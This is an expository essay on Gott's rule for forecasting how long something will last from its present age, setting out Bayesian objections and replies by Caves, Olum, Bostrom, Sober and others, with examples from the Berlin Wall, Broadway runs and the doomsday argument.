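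Sober tries this on the Soviet Union, which was about 50 years old in 1969. If the rule applies, about one in forty repressive regimes that reach that age should last more than another 1,950 years. He bets that the true proportion is far lower. He groups the Berlin Wall with other barriers that governments put up between people of one culture, and asks whether one in forty of those that reach the age of eight last more than another 312 years. He has no counts of regimes or barriers, so these are informed guesses, but they are hard to disagree with.

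Gott's rule implies that a species that has existed for a long time will probably outlast a younger one. But in 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen published evidence that, within a given group of organisms, the chance that a genus or family will die out does not depend on how long it has existed. Van Valen's explanation was that living things have to keep evolving to keep up with a changing environment. Sober gives the example of bears that need longer fur as the climate cools. Their prospects improve if their fur lengthens faster than the climate changes and worsen if it lengthens more slowly. Van Valen thought most species roughly keep pace, so their risk of extinction stays the same. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs as fast as she can to stay where she is.

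Sober admits that this evidence concerns genera and families, not single species, so it does not refute Gott directly. But if the pattern does hold for species, we can't use our species' age of 200,000 years to predict how long we have left. Gott assumes a constant risk when he calculates the range for mammals in his 2007 paper, but his range for us requires the risk to fall with age.

A long past may therefore mean a shorter future, as it does for dogs, or make no difference, as Van Valen found. For some things it may mean a longer future. Gott cites a study of 2,256 world leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who found that time spent in power was the best predictor of how much longer a leader would stay. This supports the rule better than Gott's own score of 94.55 per cent does, because the study compares leaders who had served for different lengths of time. It supports the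 direction of his prediction, but not his exact odds. Sober thinks we have to find out which pattern holds in each case: "in the absence of data, you should go out and get some."

New York plays do pass a version of his test. An anonymous referee of his paper took the 38 shows that had closed by the start of 2002 and worked out how far through its run each had been in May 1993. Nine were in the first quarter, 11 in the second, 7 in the third and 11 in the last, which is close to the even spread Gott assumes. Sober suggests that perhaps the longer a Broadway show has been running, the longer it is likely to last.

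The count does not establish that, because the gym members would be evenly spread too, even though a member who joined long ago has less time left than one who joined last week. To test it, one would have to sort the shows by age and check whether about half of the old ones, and about half of the new ones, ran for at least as long again.

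## Whether present age alone can justify a prediction

Gott's critics say that an even spread of Broadway runs does not justify forecasting the future of one show whose age he knows. Most of them use Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to argue this.

Suppose a friend has an ordinary coin and a coin with heads on both sides, and tosses one without telling you which. Your prior for the two-headed coin, meaning the probability you give it before the toss, is 50 per cent. The coin lands heads. A two-headed coin was certain to do that, and an ordinary coin had one chance in two. By Bayes's theorem, you multiply the prior for each possibility by the probability of what you saw if that possibility is true, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The two-headed coin is now twice as likely as the ordinary one, so your posterior, or updated probability,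 for it is 67 per cent. To forecast how long something will last, you do the same with every possible duration.

### From a random moment to a known age

Gott argues that a random moment has a 95 per cent chance of falling in the middle 95 per cent of the Berlin Wall's life. He concludes from this that the wall, which he knows to be eight years old, has a 95 per cent chance of lasting between two and a half months and 312 years more. Caves disputes that the second claim follows from the first.

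His most extreme example is a prisoner who wakes beside a ticking timer and knows that poison gas will fill the room when the timer reaches 30 minutes. Before he looks at the timer, he has an even chance of being in the first half of those 30 minutes. Then he sees that 20 minutes have passed. Gott's rule now gives him a one-in-three chance of surviving at least another 40 minutes, but he knows the gas will come in exactly ten.

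Gott would not use the rule here, because the prisoner already knows the total duration. But the example shows that the forecast depends on what you believed about it before you learned the age, and the delta-t argument leaves out that prior belief. P. Buch made this objection in a letter to *Nature* in 1994.

### The prior Gott chose

Gott replied by supplying a prior in which the probability of a total duration *T* is proportional to 1/*T*. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys prior, after Harold Jeffreys. It gives the same probability to every tenfold range, so a thing is as likely to last between 1 and 10 years as between 10 and 100. Gott used it to express complete ignorance of how long such things last.

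If something lasts for *T* in total and you come across it at a random moment, the chance of catching it at age *t* is proportional to 1/*T*, as long as *T* is at least *t*. Multiplying this by the prior, which is also proportional to 1/*T*, gives a posterior proportional to 1/*T*². The probability that the total duration exceeds (1+*Y*) times the present age is then 1/(1+*Y*), which is Gott's rule.

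Gott illustrates this with a problem from Jeffreys. A traveller sees a tram numbered 100 and wonders how many trams the town has, assuming that it numbers them from 1 upwards. Jeffreys's prior gives an even chance of at least 200 trams and a one-in-ten chance of at least 1,000. The Copernican principle gives the same answers, since half the trams are in the first half of the sequence. Gott thinks this agreement shows that the prior is correct, because a poll of all observers would confirm it.

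In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), Monton and Kierland defend much of Gott's reasoning but find this part circular, because it will persuade only people who already accept the Copernican principle. A poll of everyone who ever visited the Wall would also combine people who saw it when it was different ages. Everyone who visited in 1969 and used the rule would have made the same forecast, so they would all have been right or all have been wrong.

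Monton and Kierland prefer an argument from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. If you know nothing about how long a process lasts, your forecast should have the same form whether its age is ten minutes or ten years. Jaynes proved that only the Jeffreys prior meets this condition. That is a good reason to use it when we know nothing about the duration, but we rarely know so little. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014), which restates Gott's argument, calls the prior "fairly standard (albeit contentious)".

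One complaint is that the probabilities in this prior add up to infinity instead of 1. Caves sides with Gott because the posterior does add up to 1. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, thinks the problem is more serious. Gott had suggested cutting the prior off at some enormous number of years, such as 1 followed by five million zeros. Olum calculates that, with this limit, someone watching the Wall go up in 1961 should have given it about one chance in a million of lasting between 1 and 100,000 years, which nobody would have believed.

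Buch also pointed out that the rule fails for radioactive decay, where the risk of decay does not depend on age. Caves gives a similar example, an excited atom that lasts 20 minutes on average. However long it has already lasted, it has a 5 per cent chance of lasting at least another hour. Under Gott's rule, that chance would be 20 per cent if the atom were 15 minutes old. Gott concedes this when the decay rate is known, and defends the rule only when it is not.

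In another 1994 letter, Goodman accused Gott of relying on the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. As Sober explains the objection, if we know nothing about how many years something will last, we also know nothing about the square of that number, but treating all values of one as equally likely makes some values of the other more likely than others. Gott answered that some versions of the principle are sound, including his own.

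This objection undermines the assumption of a random moment but not the Jeffreys prior, which keeps the same form for squared years as for years. If we treated the square of the present age as equally likely to take any value up to the square of the total duration, the chance of lasting at least as long again would be 25 per cent instead of 50. Squared years are an artificial measure of a wall's age, but Gott faces a real choice of the same kind when he counts human history by years rather than births.

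### Long-lasting things are easier to find

Suppose a traveller visits a city on a random date. A wall that stands for 80 years is ten times as likely to be there as one that stands for eight, so finding a wall is evidence that it is long-lasting. By Bayes's theorem, the traveller must therefore multiply the prior probability of each total duration *T* by *T*. Caves argues that Gott includes the factor of 1/*T* for the observed age but omits the factor of *T* for finding the thing still in existence.

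The two factors cancel, so learning the age rules out every total duration shorter than the age and leaves the relative odds of the longer ones unchanged. Olum, who credits Buch with noticing the extra factor, checks it on a radioactive nucleus, where physicists know the right answer. The calculation gives that answer only if it includes the factor.

The effect can be very large. Suppose explorers land on a planet at a random date and find an intelligent species that is 200,000 years old. Before landing, they thought such a species would last either 400,000 or 40 million years in total, with equal probability.

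| What the explorers take into account | 400,000 years | 40 million years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| The species is alive when they land | 1% | 99% |
| It is alive and 200,000 years old | 50% | 50% |
| Its age only, leaving out the factor of *T* | 99% | 1% |

The longer-lived species is a hundred times as likely to be alive when the explorers land but, if alive, a hundred times less likely to be at the exact age they find. Gott's method uses only the second fact, so explorers who apply it become almost certain that the species is halfway through its life.

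Caves does not conclude that the rule is always wrong. With the extra factor included, the rule follows from a prior proportional to 1/*T*², in which each tenfold range is a tenth as probable as the one before. Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, also finds that Gott's result needs this prior. Under the rule, a thing's risk of ending in the coming year is roughly one divided by its age in years, or one in eight for the Wall in 1969 and one in 200,000 for our species. The Copernican principle cannot establish whether the risk really falls in this way, because that depends on facts about walls or species.

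Olum looked up the running times of Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. They did not fit the Jeffreys prior, which would put equal numbers of shows in each doubling of running time. Most runs lasted a few months or less, with a peak at 50 to 100 days. Beyond the peak, excluding a few very long runs, the probability of a running time *T* fell roughly as 1/*T* to the power 1.7. On that curve, a show past its first few months had about a 60 per cent chance of running at least as long again, which is not far from Gott's 50 per cent.

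The rule did worse with new shows. It gives a show open for four days a 97.5 per cent chance of closing within another 156 days, but in Olum's data the chance was 78 per cent. Few of the shows on Gott's list were that new, so he had few chances to make this error.

### Trams in your own town

Gott answers the objection about the missing factor by returning to the tram example. Suppose the tram numbered 100 is in your hometown. More people live in large towns than in small ones, so your hometown probably has more trams than a town picked at random. His critics say that this cancels the evidence from the tram's number, so you can conclude only that the town has at least 100 trams.

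Gott agrees with them for cases where you know how town sizes vary. If you don't, he applies the Jeffreys prior to the typical size of a town and gets the same result as before, a 50% chance that there are at least 200 trams. He says he uses this prior because he doesn't know the scale of the problem, not because he thinks the problem has no scale.

The answer depends on when Gott applies the Jeffreys prior, which represents his ignorance. He applies it to hometowns, after allowing for the fact that they tend to be large. If he had applied it to towns in general and made that allowance afterwards, he would have got no forecast, because the posterior would no longer have added up to a finite total. Monton and Kierland defend his order because they think it reasonable to apply the prior to things that exist now, since those are what we make forecasts about, though they add that rationality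 doesn't require this choice.

The mathematical disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. A prior of 1/*T*² for everything that ever exists becomes 1/*T* for the things we find in progress, so Caves and Gott can reach the same formula from the same state of ignorance. Caves calls the rule the "best bet" when you can't identify any timescale, but he thinks we usually can. For example, institutions change as one generation replaces another, and stone erodes. A visitor to the Berlin Wall could at least have thought about how long governments and their policies tend to last.

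### Could you have been born outside human history?

In 1997, Bostrom made an objection similar to Caves's, and he repeats it in *The Doomsday Argument*, where he also quotes Gott's essay. He argues that the delta-t argument works only if you could not have made your observation before the thing began or after it ended. The Berlin Wall does not meet this condition, because Gott could have visited Berlin in 1955 and found no wall. Finding one was therefore evidence about how long it would last.

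Humanity seems a better case for Gott. The factor of *T* arose because an observer could arrive too early or too late, but no human can live before or after our species exists. To restore the factor, a critic has to argue that your own existence is evidence of a large human population.

Olum argues that our early place in the order of births should not make us expect humanity to end early. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room that stands for a place in the order of births. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would start from even odds, so learning your room number would make you 99 per cent confident of heads. Olum thinks you should have been 99 per cent confident of tails before you saw the number, because there were a hundred times as many ways for you to exist. Seeing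 the number then brings you back to even odds.

Olum supports this with a thought experiment in which an experimenter draws either ten or a thousand people at random from a large pool. If you are drawn, that is evidence that she wanted a thousand, unless she had promised you a place either way. Olum says the doomsday argument treats each of us as if we had such a promise.

Garisto shows that the probabilities depend heavily on the method of selection. A prison has one block of two cells and another of six, and you are in cell 2. If the prison assigned you to a cell at random, you are equally likely to be in either block, because each has one cell with that number. But if a warden first chose a block at random and then a prisoner from it, and that prisoner is in cell 2, the odds are 3 to 1 that the warden chose the small block. Garisto finds no doomsday effect unless we make assumptions that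 he considers somewhat unreasonable.

The main reply to Olum is Bostrom's story of the "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories of the Universe, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people would think this reasoning absurd, but Olum's principle seems to support it.

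Olum is willing to accept the philosopher's conclusion if the theories were equally likely to begin with. But he suggests that they may not have been, because a theory might be less probable the larger the universe it predicts. The physicists would then still have a reason to run their experiment. However, if we also made large human populations less probable in the same proportion, that would cancel the advantage Olum gives them, and the doomsday argument would return. His answer therefore requires us to treat large universes and large human futures differently.

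Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that Gott has no right to assume that humanity will end. Gott's essay does argue for this assumption, on the grounds that our lineage is still young compared with the Universe. In 2007 Gott used the same reasoning to explain how he knew that *Cats* would close, even though it was advertised as "Now and Forever".

This argument has the same weakness as the rest of his case. He treats our early position as evidence against an endless future but gives no weight to how many more people an endless future would contain. Anyone who accepts Olum's principle will think that the two considerations cancel here as well. Monton later moved closer to Gott's view. In January 2005 he added a note to the paper's online record saying he now thought the argument "mostly right".

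### What age can still tell us

Monton and Kierland ask you to imagine visiting a park of geysers, knowing nothing about how long geysers erupt. According to signs beside them, one geyser has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years. You would hardly be surprised if the first stopped while you watched, but you would be amazed if the second did. They conclude that a greater present age is often evidence of a longer future, even where Gott's exact odds are wrong.

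The geyser example is persuasive, but it doesn't count against Caves. If half of all geysers erupt for an hour and half for a century, one that has been erupting for ten years must be the century-long kind, while one that has been erupting for ten minutes could be either. Caves's method therefore also predicts a longer future for the older geyser, because it rules out durations shorter than the geyser's present age. How much longer depends on what the visitor believed about geysers beforehand.

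Monton and Kierland accept that what present age predicts depends on the prior. A couple married for years will probably stay together longer than a couple married for weeks, but an older adult can expect fewer remaining years than a younger one. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025), which examines a Bayesian model of how people make such forecasts, gives a similar example. For someone aged 79, about the average American lifespan, the model predicts a total lifespan only a little above 79.

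They are less sympathetic to Sober's advice to get some data. They say that Gott already prefers data where they exist, and that we may have to make a forecast before we can collect any. Someone who refused to forecast without data would have to find the end of an ancient eruption no more surprising than the end of a new one.

This defence helps Gott most where we know almost nothing. Bostrom imagines a terrorist who has explosives in a truck and plans to blow up Stonehenge that night. The terrorist would be foolish to forecast the monument's future from its age. Bostrom argues that Gott can't apply the rule to humanity if he restricts it to cases where we have no other relevant information, because we know a good deal about what might destroy us or help us survive.

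Gott argues that any estimate based on knowledge of particular dangers, such as nuclear weapons, would be speculation, and that different people would reach different results. He recommends the Jeffreys prior partly because everyone can use it, which makes it suitable for public policy. But agreeing on a prior doesn't make it accurate. Because his rule uses only our species' present age, it would give the same risk of extinction if nobody had invented nuclear weapons.

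Olum thinks the length of our past is largely irrelevant to the risk that we will destroy ourselves, because we are now able to do so and do not yet have good safeguards. He expects humanity to die out or lose its technology fairly soon, or else to spread through the Galaxy and last for a very long time. Gott's rule cannot represent that view because it always makes the risk of extinction fall smoothly with age.
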